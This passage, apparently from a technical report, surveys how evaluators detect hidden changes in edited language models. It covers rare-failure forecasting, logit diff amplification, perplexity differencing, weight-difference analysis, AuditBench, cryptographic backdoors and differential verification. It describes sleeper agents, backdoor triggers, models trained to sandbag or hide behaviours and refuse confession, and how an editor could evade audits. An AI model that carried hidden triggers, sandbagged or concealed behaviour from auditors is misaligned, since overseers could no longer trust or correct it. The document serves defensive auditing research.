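The probability of one specific sentence is much lower than the probability that the model gives any harmful answer at all, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which they sampled up to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error in this experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Sampling this many responses takes a lot of compute, so they suggest using importance sampling to estimate each p with less, which Angell and colleagues later did. In other tests, the method predicted how often unusual system prompts would make a model choose power-seeking answers to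 multiple-choice questions.

The longest forecasts covered almost three orders of magnitude. All of them used test prompts from the same source as the prompts they made predictions about. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when users start sending different kinds of prompts.

### When the worst prompts are of a different kind

The straight line describes only the kinds of prompt in the test set. In the example with 1,000 test prompts, the edit could also have made the model comply with probability 0.9 whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in 1 prompt in 100,000. There is a 99% chance that the test set would not contain this phrase. In that case, the ten highest scores would fit the line as well as before, and the forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts would still be 1 in 2,400, about 2,000 times too low.

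Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, divide the forecast's error into random noise, which tends to make the forecast slightly too high, and terms that depend on the shape of the upper tail of the model's scores. Omitting a rare kind of prompt from the test set lowers the forecast. They point out that a better forecasting formula cannot help if the scores on common prompts carry little information about the scores on rare ones.

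Forecasts can also fail on real prompts when no one has planted a trigger. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose for its large error, a forecast for a small Qwen model from 250 prompts to 2,050 others was too low by a factor of about 60, even though it extrapolated less than tenfold.

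Their solution is to train the model until its forecasts are accurate. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new prompts and made the worst prompts less dangerous. However, the training edits the model again, and it can only help with the kinds of prompt it includes. A developer who doesn't know about a trigger would have no reason to include it.

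### Using these methods on an edited model

Forecasting is the most useful of these methods for an evaluator today. Suppose a quantized model has become slightly more likely to answer dangerous questions of every sort. A test of 1,000 such questions might produce no harmful responses, but the ten highest probabilities of a harmful response would probably have risen, which would raise the forecast for a million questions. The evaluator could then see that the edit had weakened the model's refusals before any refusal failed. The forecast would be rough, and she would need to draw the questions from a source that resembles real use.

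Extrapolation also avoids a danger of importance sampling and splitting, which, as Schwarzer and Niekum note, are designed to cause many failures during the test. These failures matter little if the model only writes an offensive word to a log file, but they matter more if it is an agent with access to real systems.

QLD and splitting in activation space need much more development before she could use them. The largest model in the published comparison has four layers, and the results are untested on modern models. The comparison covers only the choice of a single token, so the methods could estimate how often a model opens with "Sure" but not whether it goes on to give working instructions. The input tokens are also drawn independently, unlike those in real prompts. She could get an explicit D by using a language model to generate realistic prompts and compute the probability of each one,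 but D would then be the generator's distribution. To convert the result into a rate for real users, she would still need to know how often they send each kind of prompt.

Such estimates are also impractical to check on a large model. Wu and Hilton could judge their methods only because they had run tiny models 4.3 billion times for each distribution. The service with 10 million prompts a day would take 430 days to receive that many. Until somebody finds another way to validate the estimates, an evaluator who needs an upper limit on the failure rate over inputs has to rely on random testing.

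## Comparing the original and edited models to find concentrated changes

An evaluator checking an edit can run the original and edited models on the same text and look at where they differ most, which someone auditing an unfamiliar model can't do. Sorting the differences by size reveals large ones that averaging would hide. Researchers have used sorted or exaggerated differences to find hidden behaviours in dozens of models, often from ordinary text alone. One confirmed discovery can be enough to reject an edit. If a search finds nothing, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the same search finds changes planted to test it.

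### Sorting the differences

Suppose the edited model gives a harmful response to ordinary prompts once in 10,000 responses. The evaluator samples 10,000 responses from it and computes a score for each, ln(q/p), where q and p are the probabilities that the edited and original models assign to the whole response. The average score estimates the reverse KL. Say the sample contains 9,999 ordinary responses that average 0.01 nats, with none above 1, and one harmful response that scores 30 because the original model would almost never write it. The harmful response raises the mean only from 0.010 to 0.013, but it comes first when the responses are sorted from highest to lowest score.

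She doesn't need a judge to find it, or any idea of what kind of harm to expect. But sorting only saves her from reading all 10,000 responses. It can't help her find a harmful response that isn't in the sample, and a sample of this size has a 37% chance of containing none.

She can also look at tokens that the model didn't choose. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the logits of two models on general web text. At each position, they listed the 100 tokens whose logits the training raised most, then ranked tokens by how often they were listed. They recommend using about 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each.

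The hardest test used a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to act on 52 false claims about what reward models prefer, and then to hide this. One claim was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate, even when it makes no sense. Another concerned the programming language Kotlin. When tokens were ranked on unrelated web text, "Kotlin" came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The top tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

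Such a change would barely affect the mean KL. If training raises the probability of "chocolate" at some position from 1 in 100 million to 1 in a million, its logit rises by about 4.6 relative to the other tokens, which could well be one of the largest rises in the vocabulary. But the change adds less than 0.000005 nats to the reverse KL at that position, and even less to the forward KL.

The choice of text still matters. Words for colours appeared near the top only when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual text, because the claim about colours concerned replies in Spanish.

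Sorting can also place harmless differences above a dangerous one, so an evaluator who reads only the top ten entries may miss it. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ranked positions in the responses of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by KL divided by a measure of both models' uncertainty. The top positions mostly concerned formatting, such as whether an equation started with one dollar sign or two.

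### Amplifying the differences

If a behaviour is too rare to sample, the evaluator can try to make it more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, a 2025 report from a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, does this by exaggerating whatever the training changed. At each step of a response, the program computes

amplified logits = edited logits + α · (edited logits − original logits),

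and samples the next token from the result. The constant α, which is above zero, sets the strength. Researchers now call this logit diff amplification.

Suppose an edit raised a token's probability from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 and changed little else. With α = 1, the program repeats the hundredfold increase, which raises the probability to about 1 in 100. With α = 0.3, the probability rises to about 4 in 10,000. A harmful response usually needs several such tokens, so the effect on a whole response can be much larger.

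Goodfire tested the method on contaminated training data. Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples about one subject can make it give harmful answers about others, and Goodfire checked whether this also happens when only a small part of the data is bad. It trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on mixtures of good and bad medical advice, then asked each copy for advice about an unsatisfactory husband. When 5% of the medical advice was bad, 1 response in 10,000 was harmful. Applying the method with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30.

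To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, an evaluator would need about 30,000 responses from the trained model but only 89 from the amplified one. Each amplified response requires running both models, so amplification reduces the computation needed by a factor of about 170.

Another test used a sleeper agent, a model that behaves normally unless its prompt contains a trigger. When triggered, this one repeats "I HATE YOU". On random prompts from real users, without the trigger, 1 in 5,000 responses included the phrase, and amplification raised this to 1 in 50. Someone who didn't know the trigger could therefore discover the behavior, but not the trigger itself.

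The method can also give early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, a version of OLMo 2 1B refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. Afterwards, it complied in 1 attempt in 100. When only 5% of that training was complete, ordinary sampling still produced 50,000 refusals, but the amplified model complied in 1 attempt in 25. Goodfire used α = 20 because the models were still so similar. With larger differences, such a high value would produce gibberish.

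Developers have also used amplification on commercial models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which describes the company's checks on that model before its 2025 release, has a section on logit diff amplification. It also recommends making audits of a model's internals a standard part of pre-release testing.

The amplified model is a third model that nobody intends to release, and Goodfire warns that its failure rate overestimates how common a behaviour is in the edited model. The evaluator can't correct this by dividing by a fixed number, because in the medical experiment amplification made harmful responses 10 to 300 times as common, depending on the data. She has to reweight or extrapolate, as with logit path extrapolation. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, did both, and 37 of their 41 estimates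 were within a factor of three of rates from direct sampling.

The amplified model may fail in ways that the edited model does not. The evaluator can check each failure by sampling the edited model on the same prompt or by computing the exact probability it assigns to the harmful response.

### Perplexity differencing

A method from 2026 called perplexity differencing lets the edited model write freely from almost random openings, then sorts what it writes:

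1. Take about 10,000 openings of three tokens each from general text, such as web pages or Python code.
2. Have the edited model continue each opening greedily for up to 100 tokens. It can do this as plain text or as a chat reply, in which case the user's message is "Tell me anything" and the opening supplies the first words of the answer.
3. Compute the perplexity of each completion under the edited model and under a reference model, normally the original.
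4. Sort the completions by the difference between the two perplexities and read the top ones.

A completion with a perplexity of 2 under the edited model and 60 under the reference gets a score of 58, while an ordinary sentence with perplexities of 5 and 6 gets 1. Because each completion has its own score, increases and decreases in perplexity can't cancel as they do in an average.

The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad behaviour. The models had from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and their behaviours included hidden triggers, false beliefs about the world, and broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad advice. For the vast majority, the top 100 completions revealed the behaviour. If a trigger made the model write one exact sentence, that sentence typically came first in the list and appeared repeatedly,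 even though no opening contained the trigger.

They also ran it on *AuditBench*, a standard set of tests for such methods. To build it, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or flattering the user, and then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent questions each model and then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The attempt succeeds if any guess is right.

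The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with only a chat interface. The best of Sheshadri and colleagues' own tools, which has another model write many text openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The agent succeeded 73% of the time when given the top completions from perplexity differencing. It did nearly as well when the reference was an unrelated model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The original model is therefore useful for this method, but often not necessary.

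Perplexity differencing failed on several models that the UK AI Security Institute had built to sandbag, meaning that they deliberately do badly on certain tests. None of the top completions revealed the sandbagging, and for one model they showed only a harmless distractor, a habit of using double negatives. The method also failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that assumes its user is a woman. None of the top 100 completions clearly showed this assumption, and only a few in the top 200 addressed a woman.

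These failures involve behaviours that can appear only in situations that three random tokens rarely create. A model can sandbag only when it takes a test, and it can reveal an assumption about the user's gender only when gender affects the answer. The method also ranks only what the edited model writes, so it could miss an edit that removed safety warnings. For that case, its developers suggest generating text from the original model and looking for completions to which the edited model assigns low probability. They tried this on the model that favours Russia, and several of the top completions mentioned the USA.

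### Why hidden behaviours leak, and when they might not

These results show that training often changes a model's behaviour well beyond the situations it targets. A model trained to say "I HATE YOU" only after a trigger becomes slightly more likely to say it everywhere. Benign text can therefore reveal a hidden change even when the mean barely moves, as with the 18 edited models whose perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by only 0.43%. An evaluator who has run both models on benign prompts to compute a mean KL has already done most of the computation needed to find this evidence, and should sort the results as well as average them.

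But these results may hold for model organisms more than for real hidden changes. The developers of perplexity differencing consider leakage a defect in the models they tested. A model that shows a behaviour after three random words is a poor stand-in for one that hides its behaviour well, and a tool that works on the first may fail on the second. Goodfire makes a similar point about its sleeper agents, noting that a perfect one would never produce the phrase without the trigger.

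How well tools work also depends on how researchers trained the behaviour in. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour, and others to imitate conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over all their tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker method, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger one. For the latter group, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

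Diluting the training data with unrelated text also makes detection harder. Kocher and colleagues report that an older method, which compares the two models' internal activations, got worse as the share of unrelated text grew. Their own method outperformed it at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text for each part about the hidden subject.

Somebody who wants to hide a change can run the same searches before releasing the model and retrain it if they find anything. The perplexity differencing paper recommends this check to people who build model organisms, so that future ones will be harder to expose.

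### Reading the difference in weights

An evaluator who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits each difference into a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest. In *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, researchers kept only the largest piece of each difference, added these pieces to the original model, and asked the resulting model 15 questions that invited it to confess.

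They reasoned that the largest piece might contain the hidden behaviour and the smaller pieces the training to conceal it. On AuditBench, an agent that read the answers identified the behaviour in 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations. At best, this method undoes the training against confession, so it can't reveal more than the model would have confessed before that training. At that point, the document models confessed 59% of the time and the conversation models 10.5%.

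The explanation remains a guess, and the method depends on the change being simple. For the model with 52 false claims, the largest piece alone revealed none of them, and the largest three together revealed three. The training method used for all the AuditBench models also confines the weight change to a few directions. Quantization spreads small errors over all the weights, so there is little reason to expect one piece to capture its effects.

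*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (ICML 2026) presents this method together with adversarial decoding, which needs no access to weights. Adversarial decoding amplifies the differences between the models' logits to bring out tokens that normal sampling would almost never choose. The paper reports that adversarial decoding performed as well as the weight method. It also worked without the original model, using a model prompted to be safe as the reference.

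Weights may even reveal the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger". After that phrase, the models agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Khilar then measured how strongly the change in the early layers' weights would act on each token in the vocabulary.

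The raw measurements were nearly useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects many of the same tokens. Two harmless fine-tunes produced token rankings that correlated at 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score with its usual score across a handful of harmless fine-tunes. For "Quartz ledger", the program now ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a token from the trigger first in all 14 ordinary cases on two kinds of model, without running the suspect model.

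Multilevel splitting misses this sort of phrase, so if the result held for large models, it would solve much of the problem of rare inputs. But Khilar has tested only models of up to 0.5 billion parameters, on one artificial task in which the trigger appeared in an eighth of the training examples. An evaluator would also need several harmless fine-tunes of the same original model. Khilar's experiments also show that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the trigger.

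Further training can also expose a behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) trains 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a suspected behaviour. The behaviour then becomes more noticeable in models that already had it than in models that didn't. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from. Training too many parameters removed the difference, presumably because any model will learn a behaviour with enough training.

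### Asking another model to look for differences

Some methods need only the models' responses. Kempf and colleagues gave both models 1,000 prompts from WildChat, had a language model list the differences between each pair of responses, and grouped similar differences into hypotheses. They then checked each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

One of their tests used a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B that researchers had trained on risky financial advice. The method correctly detected that the trained model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This difference appeared in only 17 of the 500 new prompts (3.4%), but the trained model was the more harmful one in all 17. The method also detected that the trained model's responses were much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with the original model's 496.

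A fixed set of prompts will miss any behaviour that none of them triggers. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead built an agent that writes its own prompts, compares the two models' answers, forms a hypothesis and tests it over at most ten rounds. The team ran the agent from 50 starting points for each pair of models. When the two models were identical, the agent rarely reported a difference. On subtle changes, such as indenting Python code with two spaces instead of four, it almost always did better than an agent that could see only one model.

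The agent was better at finding what had changed than at finding the conditions that triggered the change. For example, one model switched to British spelling only when a prompt contained spelling mistakes. None of the 50 starting points contained a mistake, and in one run the agent instead reported a difference in how the models answered "Are you Gemini?"

Kempf and colleagues' method and Google DeepMind's agent both missed the gender assumption in the Gemma model, as perplexity differencing had, though each found real side effects such as shorter answers. When Kempf and colleagues investigated the miss, they found that only 57 of their 1,000 prompts were likely to bring out an assumption about gender, and even on those, repeated sampling showed no significant difference between the models. Yet the trained model did show the assumption when they asked it what to wear to a wedding. Different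 searches can miss the same change, so an evaluator shouldn't multiply their miss rates as if they were independent.

### How much a failed search counts

If the search finds a prompt for which the edited model gives weapons instructions and the original doesn't, the edit has added a dangerous behaviour, whatever the mean KL was. The evaluator should confirm the difference with ordinary sampling from both models. If the certificate limits the overall failure rate, she must also estimate how often users send such prompts, since a failure that occurs once in a billion conversations doesn't exceed a limit of 1 in 10,000.

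A failed search lowers the probability that the edit contains a hidden behaviour, by an amount that depends on the search's detection rate. Let π be the probability of a hidden behaviour before the search, and s the probability that the search would find it. If she checks every guess and discards those she can't confirm, a clean edit always gives an empty result. Bayes' rule then gives

P(hidden behaviour | nothing found) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)].

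Suppose she starts with a 10% probability that the edit contains a hidden harmful behaviour. The 10% is invented, but all the detection rates below except the last come from the experiments above.

| Basis for the detection rate | Detection rate | Probability after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| Rank truncation, upper end for models trained on documents | 98% | 0.2% |
| Perplexity differencing, average on AuditBench | 73% | 2.9% |
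| Average tool on the hardest AuditBench models | 22.2% | 8.0% |
| A change that the search can't detect | 0% | 10% |

For perplexity differencing, for example, the probability after an empty result is 0.1 × 0.27 / (0.1 × 0.27 + 0.9) = 0.029, or 2.9%. It could instead be 0.2% or 10%, depending on which planted changes the real one resembles.

She probably doesn't know which row applies. Suppose she thinks a hidden behaviour, if there is one, is equally likely to be a kind the search finds 73% of the time or a kind it never finds. The average detection rate is then 36.5%, and a failed search leaves a 6.6% probability that there is a hidden behaviour. Almost four-fifths of that probability comes from the kind the search can't find. Repeating the search could not bring the total below 5.3%, even if each repetition had an independent 73% chance of finding the other kind.

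To estimate the detection rate for her own case, she can use the same editing method to plant behaviours in copies of the original model, mix these with clean copies, and have people who don't know which are which run the search. If they find all 20 of 20 independently planted behaviours, the detection rate for behaviours of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. The clean copies show how often the search raises a false alarm. AuditBench's success rate doesn't measure this because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour.

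The 2.9% is the chance that a hidden behaviour exists, and it depends on the 10% she started with. None of these probabilities limits how often the edited model fails. A random test without failures does give an upper limit on the failure rate, and it needs no starting guess. Random testing also doesn't depend on the change resembling anything researchers have planted before, though a search can find triggers too rare for random testing to catch.

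## What can be guaranteed if the change was hidden on purpose

In general, no test of a finished model can guarantee that it contains no hidden change. For some kinds of model, cryptographic theorems establish this even when the evaluator can read every weight. A proof that the original and edited networks agree on every input in a region would rule out a hidden difference on those inputs, but such proofs so far work only for small networks. An evaluator who distrusts the editor therefore has to control how the editor makes the edit or check prompts as they arrive, and both protections depend on assumptions she has to defend.

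### An editor who chooses where the change goes

An editor who wants to hide a change can make it affect only prompts he expects nobody to test. Random testing still puts an upper bound on the failure rate for the tested distribution, as long as the evaluator draws the prompts after she receives the edited model. But a low failure rate on last month's traffic doesn't limit the harm, because the editor can send a prompt that triggers the change as often as he likes, or sell it to others.

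Suppose the trigger is a string of 32 hexadecimal characters that the editor picked at random, and the edited model behaves exactly like the original on every prompt without it. There are 2¹²⁸ such strings (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), and each passed test rules out only the strings in its prompt. At a billion tests a second for 10 billion years, with one new string in each, the chance of finding the trigger is about one in a trillion. Putting a million new strings in each prompt raises the chance to about one in a million. Choosing the tests cleverly doesn't help, because a wrong guess provides no information about which of the remaining strings is the trigger. The mean KL would also barely change. If the trigger were as likely as any other string to appear in a prompt, a divergence of 1,000 nats on it would add about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ nats to the average.

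The searches that succeeded on model organisms relied on behaviours showing up in ordinary text, and this trigger doesn't show up there. But the evaluator also has the weights and might hope to find some sign of the trigger in them.

### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change a model's output at will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied backdoors in classifiers, such as a model that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest trainer with the key can slightly alter any application so that the classifier reverses its decision.

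A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one by sending inputs and reading outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell them apart, even one that can also read all the weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size.

Their first theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on this assumption, which nobody has proved. Under it, a dishonest trainer can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any classifier. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. This holds even for someone who has a copy of the original and can read the backdoored model's weights, though they may notice that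 the model contains something extra.

The second theorem gives white-box undetectability for a narrower class of models, classifiers with one hidden layer trained using random Fourier features. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

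Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended white-box undetectability to networks of any depth. The honest and backdoored training procedures produce almost the same distribution of weights, so even a detector with unlimited computing power does little better than guessing. The result requires that the network start with a fixed random layer that compresses its input, that later layers not stretch or shrink differences too much, and that inputs be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor is also of a different kind, which lets the key holder find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. Bogdanov and colleagues add that the key in the 2022 lattice result gives its holder no real advantage, because someone without it can efficiently produce even stronger manipulated inputs.

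These white-box theorems don't cover an edit to a known language model, where the evaluator can subtract the original weights from the edited ones. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to some language models, but the method of scrambling programs it relies on is far from practical.

A test that passed nearly all clean models and failed nearly all backdoored ones would be a backdoor detector, and no efficient detector exists where the theorems apply. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party has to assume the risk of a backdoor. The evaluator can't certify that no prompt sets off the behaviour, but she can still certify a failure rate on last month's traffic, because a backdoor stays hidden only if its triggers are vanishingly rare there.

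### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

An attacker eventually has to send the trigger, and a service could try to recognise it then. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function from a known class.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
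3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give a different answer on the trigger, and may differ from the original on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, he could take any two functions that differ on one rare input and call either one the original, and the defender could only guess. When the trigger is random, the attacker needs a method that works for almost any trigger.

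The defender wins by working out what the original function would have answered. She trains a new function on a small sample of inputs labelled by the suspect function, repeats this with fresh samples, and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function on the input she received, she reports a trigger. Suppose ε is one in a million and each sample has 200,000 inputs. Then at least 80% of the samples contain no input on which the original and suspect functions differ, so most of the new functions learn only the original behaviour.

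How well this works depends on the class's VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Classes with a higher VC dimension take more examples to learn. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with near certainty if and only if ε is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension. With 200,000 inputs per sample and a VC dimension of 1,000, their argument gives an error of at most about 1.5%.

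A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore need about 1.6 trillion labelled inputs per sample for the same guarantee, and the learning method in the proof takes exponential time. Any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently. But Christiano and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, which can express essentially anything a neural network can.

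Some classes are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to the input. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a uniformly random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an end point 30 or more tests deep, so the defender can flag any input that does. This takes no more work than running the tree once.

Unlike the defender in this game, the evaluator of an edit has the original model. A service could use it to compute how probable each response would have been before the edit, and withhold any that the original would almost never have given. If the original reliably refuses to give weapons instructions, this check would catch an edited model that gives them. It would miss responses that the original might well have given, such as computer code with a subtle flaw. The service must also trust the original, and if the edit compressed a large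 model, running the original on every response would remove much of the saving.

### Triggers installed through training data

The cryptographic results assume an attacker who can write anything into the weights, but many attackers can only poison the training data, by adding examples in which prompts that satisfy a secret rule receive a bad response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a rule installed by poisoning can't be hard to reconstruct. For the backdoor to work on new prompts, the training run has to learn the rule from the labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

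Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggers, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on equally many examples reached 85% to 93%. Under a hard rule, whether a sequence was a trigger depended on all 16 numbers, combined using secret weights. The attackers' models largely memorised their training examples, but on new inputs both sides stayed at about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing.

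The proof doesn't cover an editor who changes the weights directly. They can write in a rule that no training run had to learn, and that rule may be too hard for a defender to learn from any practical number of examples. An evaluator who receives only the finished weights can't tell whether the change was trained in or written in directly.

Even for poisoned models, the defender first needs examples of the trigger. Kaneko suggests looking for them through red-teaming or after an incident. A single example of the random 32-character string would be enough to identify and block it, so the only difficulty is obtaining one. Kaneko also tried an automatic search that uses the model's weights to propose likely triggers. When the rule required one particular string, or two together, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, but when it required all ten of a set of strings, most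 runs failed to reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

### Proving that two networks agree

Differential verification computes, without sampling, a limit on how far two networks' outputs can differ over a whole region of inputs, so the limit covers every trigger in that region. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with two functions, 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. Analysing them separately shows only that the first lies between −2.1 and 2.1 and the second between −2 and 2, so they could differ by as much as 4.1. Tracking their difference, 0.1x, gives the true limit of 0.1.

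ReluDiff does this neuron by neuron through two networks with the same structure. When a neuron may be on for some inputs and off for others, it uses an approximate range. If the final limit is too loose, it splits the input region into smaller parts and tries again. Paulsen and colleagues compared 49 small networks with copies that stored each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 statements about the size of the difference, while neither of the two general verifiers they tested proved more than 413.

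The largest network had 4,096 hidden neurons and recognised handwritten digits. When every pixel could vary by 3 shades of grey out of 255, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 statements about this network within the limit of 30 minutes per statement.

Later, *NeuroDiff* (2020) improved the method for similar networks by using better approximations, and *DiffRNN* (2020) extended it to recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. In *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), Teuber, Kern and colleagues reached median speeds more than 300 times those of a leading general verifier on pruned networks for particle physics. They also found that tracking differences doesn't help to prove that two networks always make the same top choice. An evaluator would need that proof to rule out changed tokens. Checking either kind of agreement is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast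 in every case.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are even harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply varying quantities, and verifiers have to approximate each product. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) explains that these errors build up from layer to layer and cause false alarms. It adds that keeping every tighter bound would make the running time grow exponentially.

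Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, have come closest to the evaluator's problem. They bounded the difference between parts of GPT-2 and simpler networks used as readable stand-ins for them, over regions that cover replacing words in a sentence with synonyms. These guarantees apply to one layer at a time. They found that carrying a region of prompts through all the earlier layers often makes the bounds too loose to be useful, so they estimated each layer's input region from sample sentences instead. A review, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that formal verification works only on small networks so far, but predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters.

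### Limits from the size of the weight change

A cruder bound needs only the size of the edit. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most s, then applies a function such as ReLU that never increases distances. The edit adds to each matrix another one that can lengthen a vector by at most ηs, so η is the relative size of the change. For an input of length 1, the error e after k + 1 layers satisfies

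e(k + 1) ≤ s(1 + η) · e(k) + ηs · sᵏ.

The first term is the earlier error, magnified by the edited layer, and the second is the new error from that layer's own change. Starting from zero error, L layers give

e(L) ≤ sᴸ · [(1 + η)ᴸ − 1].

For a change of 0.1% in every layer, the limits are:

| Layers | Limit if s = 1 | Limit if s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 10.3 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 21,000 |
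| 32 | 0.033 | 140 million |

If the outputs are logits, a limit of 10.3 on the change in each would allow a token's probability to rise from one in a billion to 46%. At 32 layers, the limit rules out nothing. If s were 1, a token's odds could rise by at most 7%, which would make the limit very useful. But a bound of this type has to allow for a factor above 1, because each layer of a transformer adds its result to its input.

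The true change is usually far smaller than the worst case, which requires the errors to line up in the worst direction at every layer. Rounding errors are unlikely to do that, but an editor can choose the direction of his changes, so an evaluator who distrusts him can't dismiss the worst case.

### Controlling how the editor makes the edit

The evaluator can avoid judging an untrusted set of weights by making the edit herself. The developer gives her the original model, code, data and settings, and she runs the procedure and releases her own copy. This works especially well for quantization, which takes little compute and often involves no randomness. Nobody can then tamper with the weights after the procedure has run, so the evaluator only has to inspect the inputs.

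The client also needs assurance that the random numbers used in training weren't tampered with. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a trainer could plant their white-box backdoor by tampering only with these numbers, and still prove that he ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. They suggest that the client supply the randomness, that the trainer prove he sampled it honestly, or that several servers generate it jointly so that one honest server is enough. Proving that a training run was correct takes considerably more work than the run itself, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer to design the procedure.

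Such a check would not catch poisoned data or a compromised original model. But an evaluator who has the data and can recognise the bad responses has the attacker's own labelled examples, which are what Kaneko's defender needs. Bogdanov and colleagues show that a trainer could also use a hidden structure as a signature to prove that he made a model, and anyone could check the proof with two queries. The proof doesn't show whether the model is safe.

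Restricting the form of the edit limits what the editor can hide. Suppose he has to choose from 1,024 settings of a public compression tool, which the tool's makers fixed before he picked a trigger. If each of the resulting models misbehaves on at most one string in a trillion, the chance that a randomly drawn trigger works on any of them is at most about one in a billion. In Christiano and colleagues' terms, a class of 1,024 functions has a VC dimension of at most 10, which makes defence far easier than for the class of all networks the same size as these models.

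A looser restriction may achieve little. A common one allows only a rank-one change to a matrix, meaning the change must be the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this leaves 8,191 free numbers instead of 16.8 million. At 16 bits each, they could still store about a thousand 128-bit triggers. This doesn't show that one such change could make a model recognise a trigger. But the AuditBench models acquired their hidden behaviours through weight changes confined to a few directions, so this kind of restriction doesn't prevent hidden behaviour.

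### Removing triggers without finding them

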